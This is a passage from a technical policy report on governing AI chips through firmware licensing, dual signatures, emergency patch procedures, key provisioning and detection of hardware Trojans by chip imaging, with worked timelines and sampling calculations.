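The table assumes that version 13 has both signatures on day 0 and that version 12's flaw leaves the license check intact. Licenses last 30 calendar days, with no spare licenses, and a trial period lasts 14 days. In cases where licenses set a minimum firmware version, every license issued from day 0 onward requires at least version 13.

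| Remedy | Last day to leave version 12 | When the chip can no longer load version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint floor | None | When the owner installs version 13 |
| Separate floors | None, unless licenses also carry the order to raise the floor | At the first restart after the order arrives |
| Joint floor with a trial period | None | 14 days after the owner installs version 13 |
| License minimum | Day 30 | Never, but no new license works with version 12 |
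| License minimum and joint floor | Day 30 | Day 30 at the latest |
| License minimum, joint floor and trial period | Day 30 | Day 44 at the latest |

If licenses expire evenly through the month, half of the chips have to move to version 13 by day 15. In the last row, an owner could reload version 12 between days 30 and 44 but would have no license to run it. The trial therefore protects against a faulty version 13 without extending the deadline.

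Separate floors can leave a chip that accepts nothing:

1. On day 0, the authority has not yet countersigned version 13, but it sends out an order that raises its own floor to 13.
2. The order reaches a chip on day 5. The chip keeps running version 12, because the boot ROM checks versions only at start-up.
3. On day 9, the data centre loses power and the chip restarts. Version 12 is below the floor, and version 13 has only one signature.

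The chip stays unusable until the authority countersigns version 13 or a later release, which may never happen. A joint floor makes step 1 impossible. If the only minimum were in the license, the same mistake would stop the chip when its license expired, but the chip could still load version 12 in the meantime.

A joint minimum version without a trial of the new firmware can leave a chip with no working firmware. In Caliptra's scheme, the minimum for the main firmware follows the version number of whatever signed firmware the chip loads, so if version 13 crashed after start-up, the chip could no longer go back to version 12. Caliptra also has fuses that set a maximum version for the manifest, and if that maximum were below the minimum, the chip would have nothing to load.

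### Owners who wait and signers who cheat

When a license sets the minimum firmware version, each owner can choose when to update during the 30 days. Aarne and Petrie point out that, if chips prevent rollback, a state could quietly delay an update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. If the rivals updated on day 1 and the state waited until day 29, it would have this advantage for 28 days, in which 100,000 chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

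Shorter licenses reduce the advantage of installing an update late. The signers could also write a common starting date into version 13, so that a new rule takes effect everywhere on day 30 and nobody loses anything by installing early. This works only for new rules, because an owner who is exploiting a flaw in version 12 gains from every day of delay.

License minimums also allow secret extensions of old firmware, since anyone who could use the authority's key could issue a license on day 40 that still accepted version 12. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature easily proves that somebody signed something, but proving that a signer did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

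Once a chip's minimum firmware version is 13, no license or extension can make it run version 12 again, so a state that planned to cheat would have to keep some chips from ever loading version 13.

Attestation can expose those chips if the report includes the floor. A report of the running version is weaker evidence, because the owner of a chip whose floor is still 12 can install version 13, send the report and return to version 12. Petrie suggests adding the floor to reports that do not already include it. The report should also show the state of Caliptra's fuse for disabling rollback protection, which CHIPS Alliance reserves for development and manufacturing devices.

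AMD's design makes such a report harder to fake. The processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and its firmware's version numbers, and it can compute keys only for its current version and earlier ones. If a governed chip worked this way, flawed version 12 firmware could put false statements in a report but could not sign it with version 13's key. AMD's processor also never signs with a key for a version later than the one it has committed to, so a signature with version 13's key would show that the chip could no longer return to version 12.

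The authority could demand such a report from every registered chip by day 30. Suppose a state with 100,000 chips supplied 98,000 reports and said that the other 2,000 chips had been lost in transit, which is the excuse Aarne and Petrie anticipate. The authority could not tell from the missing reports alone whether the chips were lost or running in a secret data centre. If the 2,000 chips were working together at 10^15 FLOP a second each, they would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, whereas 20,000 missing chips would need about two months.

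An ordinary thief would gain little from missing chips, because the authority would not renew their licenses and the chips would stop working within 30 days. A state that could also get licenses or extensions signed in secret could keep the chips running on version 12, and the authority would have to find them by inspection.

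## Urgent security fixes that need a second signature

The timetable for replacing version 12 started the day version 13 received both signatures. Under arrangement C, the second signature takes time because the authority has to read the new code before its approval means anything. Meanwhile, anyone who knows about the flaw can keep exploiting it.

The harm from a slow countersignature depends on whom the flaw hurts. If outsiders can use the flaw to attack the chip's owner, for example by copying a customer's model out of the chip's memory, the owner stays exposed until the review ends. An owner who is using a flaw to evade the authority's rules will not install the fix until his license forces him to. The delay therefore mostly hurts owners who would have updated promptly.

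### From report to installed firmware

Chipmakers often learn of flaws from outsiders. NVIDIA asks for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps a flaw quiet while the company prepares a fix. It credits several outside researchers with finding flaws numbered in 2026. The chipmaker reproduces the problem, writes a fix, tests it on every affected product and signs it. Under arrangement C, the authority then checks that the binary (the file of machine code that chips will load) was built from the source code the authority received, reads the changes and adds its signature.

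No chipmaker and authority have run this process, so this timeline is illustrative. Suppose attackers are already using the flaw when the chipmaker confirms it on day 0. The chipmaker has a fix by day 4, and finishes testing and signs on day 7. The authority needs six days: one to check the binary, four to read the changes and one to assemble the people who control its key. Licenses last 30 days, with no spares. New licenses require the fixed version as soon as the authority signs it, or as soon as the chipmaker does if it signs alone.

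| | Chipmaker signs alone | Authority starts after the chipmaker signs | Authority reads drafts from day 4 | Emergency release, reviewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority signs the fix | Never | Day 13 | Day 9 | Day 13 |
| Owners can install the fix | Day 7 | Day 13 | Day 9 | Day 7 |
| Last license for the old version expires | Day 37 | Day 43 | Day 39 | Day 43 |

A careful owner waits 13 days for the fix instead of seven, and an owner who is evading a limit gets six more days on top of 37. In those six days, 100,000 chips running at 10^15 FLOP a second could perform about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of a 10^26 limit.

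Four days of reading is plausible only if the reviewers already know the code. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, or three working weeks if they split the work evenly. The Caliptra team then fixed the flaws, and the consultants checked the fixes in the week of 9 October. The code is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but it had hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer rather than the compiler must prevent them. The consultants didn't have time to review all of these blocks, so they concentrated on the ones an attacker could reach.

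Caliptra is a small, open project, and reviewing the firmware of a whole AI chip would take much longer. An authority would therefore need to finish a full review of an earlier release before the first emergency. Aarne and Petrie add that agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows, so one day may also be too short to assemble the key-holders.

### Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

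European law can require a manufacturer to report a flaw before a fix exists. As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which would include AI chips sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

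In the example, the chipmaker would send its warning by day 1 and its notification by day 3, a day before it finished writing the fix. Waiting for a countersignature would not breach these duties, since they set no deadline for the fix. But more people would know about the flaw while the authority was still reviewing the fix.

From 11 December 2027, the Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to release security updates separately from new features. A chipmaker waiting for a countersignature could be unable to comply with both sets of rules unless the law recognised the authority's review as part of the process.

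The Act's reporting duty would not cover a flaw used only by owners to get round limits on their own chips, because the Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if somebody has used it without the system owner's permission. An agreement on AI chips would need its own reporting duty for such flaws, with the authority among those notified.

### Early access to the fix

The simplest way to save time is to let the authority read a draft while the chipmaker is still testing. In the example, this cuts the delay from six days to two. The authority would receive the draft under embargo, promising to keep the flaw secret until the fix is out.

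The authority then holds a description of a working attack on the world's AI chips before any owner can defend against it. Its staff would come from member states whose intelligence agencies would want that description, and a leak might be impossible to trace. The authority could limit the number of readers and log every access, but having fewer readers would slow the review.

A dishonest chipmaker could submit a clean draft of a fix and then slip a change into the final version, so the authority has to compare the two. A chipmaker could also label ordinary releases as urgent to get them less scrutiny. If the authority is slow, the flaw could become public before the fix has its second signature, because people who find flaws often set a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists.

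### Matching the binary to the source

Reading source code is pointless if the chipmaker ships something else. Reproducible builds solve this problem by ensuring that the same source code produces the same binary, bit for bit, on any computer. Ordinary builds rarely do this because compilers and packaging tools often insert the date or the names of folders on the programmer's computer, or arrange pieces of code in an order that depends on timing. Developers have to remove each of these differences and specify the exact version of every tool.

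The authority could then check a release in five steps:

1. It receives the source code, the list of tools with their hashes, and the build instructions.
2. It builds the firmware on its own machines, without help from the chipmaker.
3. It removes the signatures from the chipmaker's file, since it cannot produce the chipmaker's signature itself.
4. It hashes both files and compares the digests.
5. If they match, it countersigns that digest and no other.

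Once the first build works, machines can do nearly all of this within hours, so the authority has no good reason to be slow at this step. But a match proves only that the source and the binary correspond. A back door in the source would appear in both binaries, as would one inserted by a tampered compiler that both the chipmaker and the authority used. Building with a second, independently written compiler helps expose such tampering but takes more work.

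A chipmaker can also weaken the check by withholding part of the source. It might say that a supplier owns one component and provides it only as machine code, and the authority would then be comparing that code with itself. If the chipmaker's builds often failed to match for innocent reasons, reviewers would get used to excuses and could let a malicious mismatch through. The authority should refuse to countersign any release that does not match, and it has to set that rule before an emergency puts it under pressure to sign.

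### Reading only what changed

If the authority trusts an earlier release and the builds match, it can limit its review to the changes since that release. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, already does this in its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes how a device maker gives its reviewer the changes in code, documentation and architecture since the last reviewed release. The reviewer then focuses on the new features and looks for new gaps in the threat model, the list of attacks the device should withstand.

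Small code changes can have large effects on security. In Caliptra, Kisliakov and colleagues found that the surrounding chip could interfere with the hardware that computes hashes, so that the ROM verified a clean firmware image but ran a malicious one. Such an attack would defeat both the chipmaker's signature and the authority's, and the ROM in chips already on sale could not be corrected. A related weakness could release the lock on the same hardware too early. A reviewer who read only the changed lines might see a single "unlock" command move up a few lines and find nothing wrong.

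A chipmaker could exploit this by spreading a back door over several releases, each harmless by itself. Kisliakov and colleagues warn that attackers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Aarne and Petrie point out that even an open design can hide a deliberate weakness, citing the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. In an emergency, the authority could require the chipmaker to justify each changed line, then review the whole firmware at longer intervals.

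Reviewing only the changes also makes it harder for a slow authority to excuse a delay, because there is little to read and anyone with access can count the changed lines. This works only if the chipmaker doesn't bundle the fix with new features. An emergency release should contain just the fix, much as the Cyber Resilience Act will call for separate security updates.

### An emergency signature that expires

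All these methods still leave some delay. To remove it, the chip could accept a fix signed only by the chipmaker, but for a limited time. If the authority countersigned within that time, the fix would become permanent. Otherwise the chip would return to the last version that both had signed.

Nobody has published such a mechanism for AI chips, but fuses and a timer would be enough to build one. In this sketch, a timer that firmware cannot change restarts the chip every 24 hours while it runs an emergency release. At each start, the boot ROM does the following:

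```
def choose(new, last_joint):
    if valid_maker(new) and valid_authority(new):
        return new
    if valid_maker(new) and new.row < NUMBER_OF_ROWS:
        if fuses_blown(new.row) < 7:
            blow_next_fuse(new.row)
            return new
    return last_joint
```

Each emergency release specifies a row of seven fuses, and the chip uses one each time it starts. The release can therefore run for at most seven days, or less if the chip restarts more than once a day. If 100 fuses are free, the chip can handle 14 emergencies in its lifetime. An emergency release must not raise the minimum firmware version, because the chip could then not return to its earlier firmware.

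The time limit must be longer than the review but shorter than the time a dishonest chipmaker needs to do damage. In the example, the review takes six days, so a seven-day limit would be just enough. In seven days, 100,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP without the authority's controls. Fourteen days would give the authority more margin, but the same chips could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to finish a training run that the rules forbid.

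A chipmaker could also use the seven days to do things that outlast the release, such as copying customers' data or extracting the secret used to sign attestation reports. The boot ROM would therefore have to lock the fuses and hide long-lived secrets before the emergency code started. An emergency path is much safer if a separate guarantee processor enforces the licenses and limits and has no emergency path of its own. The chipmaker could then repair the AI chip quickly but couldn't use a repair to remove the licenses and limits.

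The chipmaker could also use the emergency key in secret. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, a Microsoft post, describes a signing service that signs a file only if a tamper-resistant public record, or ledger, already has a valid entry for it. Microsoft runs a similar transparency service for Azure, its cloud platform. If the emergency key existed only inside such a service, and the authority could read the ledger, the chipmaker could not give one customer a special release without leaving a record. The authority would still have to trust whoever ran the service.

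If an emergency release expires unless the authority countersigns it by a deadline, a slow authority can reject a good fix by doing nothing, and chips go back to the version with the known flaw. Letting the fix stand unless the authority objects in time would protect owners from delay, but releases would also stand whenever the authority was overwhelmed, which a chipmaker could cause by sending several emergency releases in a week. A compromise might borrow the majority extension from Aarne and Petrie's expiring firmware. A smaller group within the authority could then prolong an emergency release once, while a permanent countersignature would still require the full vote.

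### Restricting chips while the review runs

The authority could instead leave the old firmware in place and limit what chips may do until it has signed the fix. It would stop renewing ordinary licenses, and chips would drop to the baseline ruleset as their licenses expired. This works against owners who evade the rules, because a loophole for large jobs is of little use on a chip limited to small ones.

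Restricting chips to small jobs works poorly against outside attackers, because a restricted chip can still leak a customer's model if the flaw is in its memory protection. The restriction also takes effect slowly. If 30-day licenses expire evenly through the month, only 43% of chips would be restricted by day 13, when the authority signs the fix. Turning off the flawed feature itself would be more useful, provided the firmware already has a setting for that.

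Both sides could abuse restrictions on chips while a fix is under review. A chipmaker could exaggerate a flaw in an old product to push customers towards a new one. The authority would lose nothing by taking its time, while owners went without working chips, and a state with influence over the review could demand something in return for speed. A time limit on the restriction would limit this pressure, but once it expired, chips would have to either return to normal with the flaw still open or accept the fix unreviewed.

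### A laboratory's signature on audited firmware

The authority could use some outside reviewers. Under S.A.F.E., which the Open Compute Project launched with Microsoft and Google in October 2023, approved independent firms review firmware and sign the result. Kondziela and colleagues, who work for one of these firms, NCC Group, describe three levels of review. The first looks for flaws that could compromise a component, the second examines how components interact, and the third covers physical attacks. In one recent review, NCC Group tried to bypass a device's secure boot by disturbing the main chip and soon found that such attacks were plausible.

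After the device maker has fixed the problems and the reviewers have retested, the reviewers can produce a Short Form Report. According to *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, this is a signed file that contains hashes of the reviewed firmware, the remaining security issues, and the names of the maker and the reviewer. A customer can use it as follows:

1. Check the device's attestation report against the maker's reference values, as usual.
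2. Compare the hashes in the attestation report with those in the Short Form Report and check the reviewer's signature.
3. Apply a rule of its own, such as accepting only firmware with no open issue of medium or higher severity.

Microsoft's post describes the Short Form Report as a secondary signature on the firmware. If a thief stole the maker's key and signed malicious code, step 1 might still succeed because the thief might also have altered the reference values, but step 2 would fail because no reviewer had signed the code's hash. This check happens outside the chip, so it can't stop unapproved code from starting, as a countersignature under arrangement C does. It lets a customer notice the code and refuse to use the device.

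The hash also ties the review to one exact binary. Reviewers mostly read source code, so their signature is only as reliable as their evidence that the binary was built from that source. Reproducible builds are again needed to provide that evidence.

AI chips have started to appear in the programme. According to Bryankel's *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (2023), AMD was among the first companies to prototype a published short-form audit, for its MI300X GPUs. Microsoft later reported eight approved review firms.

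An authority could not adopt S.A.F.E. unchanged, because the device maker has too much control over it. Kondziela and colleagues explain that the programme has no pass or fail and that nothing becomes public unless the maker asks for it. The detailed findings stay private too, according to *Open Compute Project*, a page by Tetrel, another of the review firms. A dishonest chipmaker could therefore keep quiet about a bad review, or hire a firm it expected to be lenient. The reviewers' one defence is to refuse to issue a Short Form Report if the maker has not given them enough information.

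The Open Compute Project has since added minimum requirements. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a promotional article for a review service, a companion standard from January 2026 requires rollback protection and quantum-resistant firmware signatures. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. Tetrel adds that device makers declare their own compliance and reviewers check the declarations.

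If the chipmaker and the authority share signing, the authority would need to choose the laboratory, receive its full findings directly and pay it from a fund that the chipmaker could not cut off. A laboratory that already knew the code could then send the authority a signed hash soon after a fix was ready, and the authority would only have to check that signature and the build. Letting the laboratory sign in place of a slow authority would be even faster, but it would bring back the 2 of 3 rule, and the authority would lose its veto because the chipmaker's and laboratory's signatures would be enough.

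### The CrowdStrike outage and the line between code and data

A final way to move quickly is to change a data file that the firmware reads instead of the firmware itself. If data files need only one signature, they can go out within minutes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, updated its software this way, and in July 2024 one such update caused a worldwide computer outage.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, to watch for attacks. A mistake there can crash the whole computer. Microsoft had certified Falcon's driver, so a second party had checked the code. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike also sent out small content files specifying what the driver should look for, and those did not need certification. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one such file on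 19 July at 04:09 UTC as part of its regular operations. More than 8 million Windows machines crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The fault lay partly in the certified code and partly in the data. According to the company's explanation, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the program that checked content files before release expected 21 inputs, but the driver's interpreter received only 20. The new file required a comparison with the 21st input, so the interpreter read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. Nobody had tested a file that made real use of the 21st field. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software's usual number of installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

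Microsoft's certification had not exposed the bug, because nothing triggered it until a particular file arrived. A countersigner who reviews firmware only with its current settings likewise learns little about how it will behave with later ones. The review has to cover every file the firmware would accept, which is feasible only if the format is narrow. A list of twenty numbers, each within a fixed range, is unlikely to cause unexpected behavior, and testers can try the highest and lowest values. A file of patterns, formulas or classifier weights behaves much more like a program, so it is harder to review this way.

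Whether a file counts as firmware or configuration data should therefore depend on what it can make the chip do, whatever it is called. One signature is enough for a file that only sets numbers within agreed ranges, as under graded approval. A file that can do more should need the same two signatures as firmware and follow the same emergency procedure, if there is one.

A chipmaker would have a reason to move behaviour out of firmware and into data, since changes to data would not need a countersignature. For example, a table of performance settings might include the time between license checks, and a later version could raise it from an hour to ten years. The authority should ask for a list of every file the firmware reads and what each field controls. An authority that wanted more power could insist that even a fan-speed table counts as firmware, which would give it a veto over routine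 maintenance.

Under the split, the authority would be just as likely to repeat CrowdStrike's mistake, because it signs usage policies alone and the chipmaker's firmware has to interpret them. An authority rushing out a policy to close a loophole could crash every governed chip at once. It could test each policy on the chipmaker's current firmware and release it to 1% of chips first, so that a bad file would stop 10,000 chips out of a million. Chips also need a way out of a restart loop, so if a chip crashes twice while loading a new policy, the boot code could go back to the previous one. The chip would have to report the change, because an owner who disliked the new policy could cause the crashes on purpose to avoid it.

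## Checking that the authority's key is in the chip

A second signature adds protection only if the chip checks it against the authority's public key and accepts no other key in its place. The authority has to confirm both points without controlling production, since the chipmaker designs the chip and a factory working for the chipmaker fabricates it. It is fairly easy to show that the right key is in the chip, but much harder to show that no other key would work in its place.

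### Mask ROM or fuses

Designers can put a root key in mask ROM or in fuses. A key in mask ROM is the same in every chip, and anyone with the layout file can read it. Fuses are blank when the factory finishes the silicon, and a machine then writes the key or its hash into each chip separately.

Petrie (2025) chose mask ROM because writing the key after manufacture allows accidental or intentional misconfiguration. For example, a dishonest operator could write the authority's key into the chips inspectors will test and a different key into the rest. To do this with mask ROM, he would need a second version of at least one mask, the stencil through which the factory prints a layer of the circuit. Mask ROM also makes inspection more efficient, because an inspector who compares one chip with the layout learns something about every chip made from the same masks, whereas with fuses he learns only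 about that chip.

Putting the key in mask ROM makes the scheme less flexible. The authority has to generate its key before the chipmaker finishes the design, and a wrong digit would spoil every chip made from those masks. Changing the key later would require a new mask and wouldn't update chips already sold. Petrie's precaution of giving each batch its own key would require a mask for each batch. As a compromise, the chipmaker could print the hashes of several authority keys in mask ROM and use fuses only to mark keys as revoked. Nobody could then add a key after manufacture, but the authority would still have spares.

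### Testing for the right key

To find out whether the authority's key is present, a tester can give the chip a license signed with it. A chip that accepts the license might accept anything, though, so the test needs three parts:

1. A genuine license from the authority, which the chip should accept.
2. The same license with one bit of the signature changed, which it should refuse.
3. A license with a valid signature from some other key, which it should refuse.

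The third part of the test matters for designs like Caliptra, which accepts any owner's key if the fuses for the hash of the owner's key are empty. If an authority took the owner's place, a chip with no authority key would pass the first two parts. Under arrangement C, the tester would repeat the test with firmware files.

Factories already test chips extensively for manufacturing faults, so they could run this test on every chip. It would catch a fuse that failed to blow, because one wrong bit in the stored hash makes the chip reject the authority's real key. In Petrie's 2024 design, each accepted license uses up a fuse, so the test would use up one of the licenses the chip can accept.

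### Why testing can't rule out a second key

Suppose the chip contains this check:

```
if valid(authority_key, license) or valid(hidden_key, license):
    enable_compute()
```

A chip that also accepts licenses signed with a hidden key passes all three parts of the test. To discover this, the tester would need a license signed with the hidden key's private half, which only the key's owner has. That owner could sign licenses the authority had never seen.

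A hidden path need not involve a key. For example, the chip could switch off its license check when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that someone can hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious alteration to a chip's circuits, from any realistic amount of testing by making its trigger rare enough.

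A circuit that watches for alterations doesn't solve the problem, because whoever alters the chip during manufacture can alter that circuit too, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out. To rule out a second key, the authority needs evidence about how the chip is built.

### Reviewing the design

An authority can't assume that a chip's designer is honest, although much research on hardware security is based on that assumption and focuses on threats from the factory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the authority would have to check both that the claimed design has no back door and that the manufactured chip matches the design.

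Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language. Software turns the description into a netlist (a list of components and the connections between them) and then into a layout, the drawing that the factory prints. The description is the easiest version for reviewers to read, but the factory uses only the layout. A chipmaker could therefore show reviewers a clean description and send the factory a layout with an extra key.

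The authority could rerun the design software and compare layouts, much as it would rebuild firmware from source. According to Baker and colleagues, this is expensive and may not give identical results, since modern design tools use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip and sacrifice repeatability for speed. Alternatively, the authority could extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist, using methods the industry developed for patent disputes and failure analysis. The reviewers must also look for analogue components that have no counterpart in the netlist.

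Finding the authority's key in the layout doesn't prove that the chip depends on it. Baker and colleagues warn that a security module could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters. Reviewers could check for this by starting from the signal that enables the compute units and tracing back every circuit that can change it. Any route that bypasses the authority's check is a mistake or a back door. This tracing is manageable on a small security processor but harder on an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and many ways to move data.

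If rival states can't agree on a reviewer, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and make its own security processor to a common specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A key hidden in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same key. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device if they believed the blocs were not colluding. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure to protect the circuit that compares the outputs, perhaps by nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Either bloc could also lock the device by making its processor give wrong answers.

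### Ceremonies, fuse programming and attestation

If the authority's key goes into fuses, design review can show only that there is a place for it. Baker and colleagues count secure key generation among the problems that an untrusted designer or manufacturer creates, but published proposals say little about how to write the key under supervision. A procedure might look like this:

1. The authority generates its key pair inside a signing device, in front of witnesses from several states, and publishes the hash of the public key.
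2. A machine at the factory writes the hash into each chip while staff from the authority and the chipmaker watch.
3. The machine reads back every key slot on the chip, including the ones that should be empty, and compares them with the published values.
4. The machine blows a fuse that prevents anyone from writing to the key slots again.

Step 3 has to cover the empty slots because the license test would not reveal an extra key in one of them. But the witnesses see only a screen showing what the chip returned, not the fuses blowing, and a dishonest chipmaker could design the chip to report a slot as empty when it holds a key.

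Attestation has the same weakness. A chip could include the hash of the authority's key in its signed report, so that any owner could check the key years later. This would reveal whether a factory had written the wrong key by mistake. But on NVIDIA's chips the chipmaker supplies the signing secret, and malicious firmware could hide its own changes. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may have to remove a chip's layers and scan the memory that holds its firmware, ideally only the firmware's first stage. The two sides could also produce the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up in an environment that keeps the code confidential.

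### Overseeing production

Even if the original design is honest, someone could alter it before it reaches the factory. Dorschel and colleagues note that one person with access to the layout files could swap a few components, and the factory would then print the altered design following its normal routine. They recommend protecting the files with authentication, strict access controls and a log of changes. An authority that had reviewed a layout could hash it and confirm that the factory had received the same file.

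*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible. It would include cameras, interviews with employees and audits of inventory. Aarne and Petrie describe a fuller system for guarantee processors:

- The factory's machines would be locked to the approved design, and only a representative of the international body could authorise a different one.
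- Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would have somebody on site.
- Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every processor.
- Each production line's output would go to test sites chosen at random.
- Inspectors would take about one finished device in 1,000, feed it unusual inputs, check that its tamper defences worked, and compare detailed images of the chip with the design.
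- Each customer would receive a random mixture of devices, so nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch.

To get altered devices past these checks, an attacker would have to corrupt several machines, send the affected batches to a test site they controlled, and hope that the final sample missed them. Aarne and Petrie expect that even if the checks were imperfect, other attacks would be easier than this one. They propose publishing the procedures and paying intelligence agencies to try to defeat them.

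### How many chips to examine

If a chipmaker hides a key in the masks, every chip will contain it, so examining one chip thoroughly could reveal it. A factory that alters only some chips is harder to catch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that destructively analysing a few chips would not show that the rest of the batch is unaltered. The factory would not need to know which chips it had altered, because the altered chips could all respond later to an automatic attack.

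Suppose somebody alters *n* chips, and inspectors examine each chip with probability *p*. All the altered chips escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If inspectors examine one chip in 1,000 and there are 1,000 altered chips, the chance that they examine at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, although their footnote mislabels the formula as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered chips. For a 95% chance, inspectors need to examine 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, of the chips, which is about 3,000 out of a million instead of 1,000.

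| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Rate needed for a 95% chance | Chips examined out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 950,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 0.03% | 300 |

Sampling therefore works well against someone who needs thousands of altered chips for a forbidden training run, but it does little against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie say may take only one compromised device.

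These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the 63% would fall to 39%. Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, they would image one chip in 10,000 overall, and the chance of finding a hidden key among 1,000 altered chips would drop to 9.5%. The other tests on the sample would probably not find the key.

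Chips must also be assigned to test sites at random. Suppose an attacker has altered 1,000 chips, one of four test sites is corrupt, and each site tests one in every 1,000 chips delivered to it. If chips are assigned at random, about three quarters of the altered ones go to honest sites, and the chance of catching at least one is 53%. If the attacker can send all the altered chips to the corrupt site, the chance is zero.

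One altered chip would make every chip from the same production line suspect. The authority could use chip IDs to refuse licences for those chips, but each customer had received a random mixture, so this would stop a few chips in many data centres at once.

### What imaging experiments have found

To examine a chip destructively, a laboratory removes the packaging, polishes or etches away one layer at a time, and photographs each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Older methods compare these images with a chip known to be genuine, called a "golden chip". An authority that distrusts the factory has no such chip, so it has to compare the images with the layout file.

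Puschner and colleagues ran a public experiment of this kind in 2023. As Dorschel and colleagues describe it, the data set pairs microscope images of four chips, taken from the back, with the chips' layouts. The chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes (smaller numbers mean smaller components). The experimenters had swapped a few standard cells, the ready-made small circuits from which designers assemble a chip, for others, so the images and layouts disagreed in a few places. Software looked for these mismatches by comparing each cell's image with an example of the type it should have been.

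Dorschel and colleagues repeated the search in 2026 with a different method. They located the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each type of cell into a reference pattern, which removed most of the noise. They also compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different jobs, to see which pairs had identical dot patterns.

| Process | Swapped cells found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swapped cells found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs with identical dots |
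|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The newer method found every swap, including the three that the 2023 software missed at 28 nm. It raised many false alarms at 65 nm, where it classified bright flaws in the images as vias. The computing took at most about a day per chip on a laptop, and reviewing the reference patterns took two to four hours.

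The last column is more worrying because most of the lookalikes are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. If an attacker swapped these, no method based on the dots could detect the swap, even with perfect images. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better microscopes would help but not solve the problem, because the cells become more alike as components shrink.

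To show what such swaps could do, they altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Three swaps in a 65 nm version, or two in a 28 nm version, made every program pass the processor's privilege check. Any program could then read protected memory or bypass secure boot. They simulated the altered designs but did not manufacture them.

An alteration this simple would probably fail the three-part license test, because a chip that accepts every signature also accepts bad ones. To pass, the attacker would have to add a secret trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues say would take many more swaps. The license test and the imaging therefore make each other more effective, since each extra swap gives the imaging another chance to detect the alteration, unless the attacker can build the whole trigger from lookalikes.

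Designers can also remedy this by leaving out the cell types in the identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm version without these nine types, its area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer match the cell it replaced. An authority could study each cell library once, then require every chip it countersigns for to omit such cells.

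Some alterations don't change the dots. An attacker inside the factory can change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape by altering the doping, the impurities that make silicon conduct. Special microscope techniques can reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole chip. They excluded such attacks from their study and consider practical defence impossible against an attacker with unlimited power over the factory.

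### The distance to current AI chips

Petrie says AI chips are made on processes below 7 nm, several generations beyond the most advanced chip in these experiments. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalikes will become more common as components shrink. Their evidence is weak because it comes from only four cell libraries, and the three older ones scored about the same.

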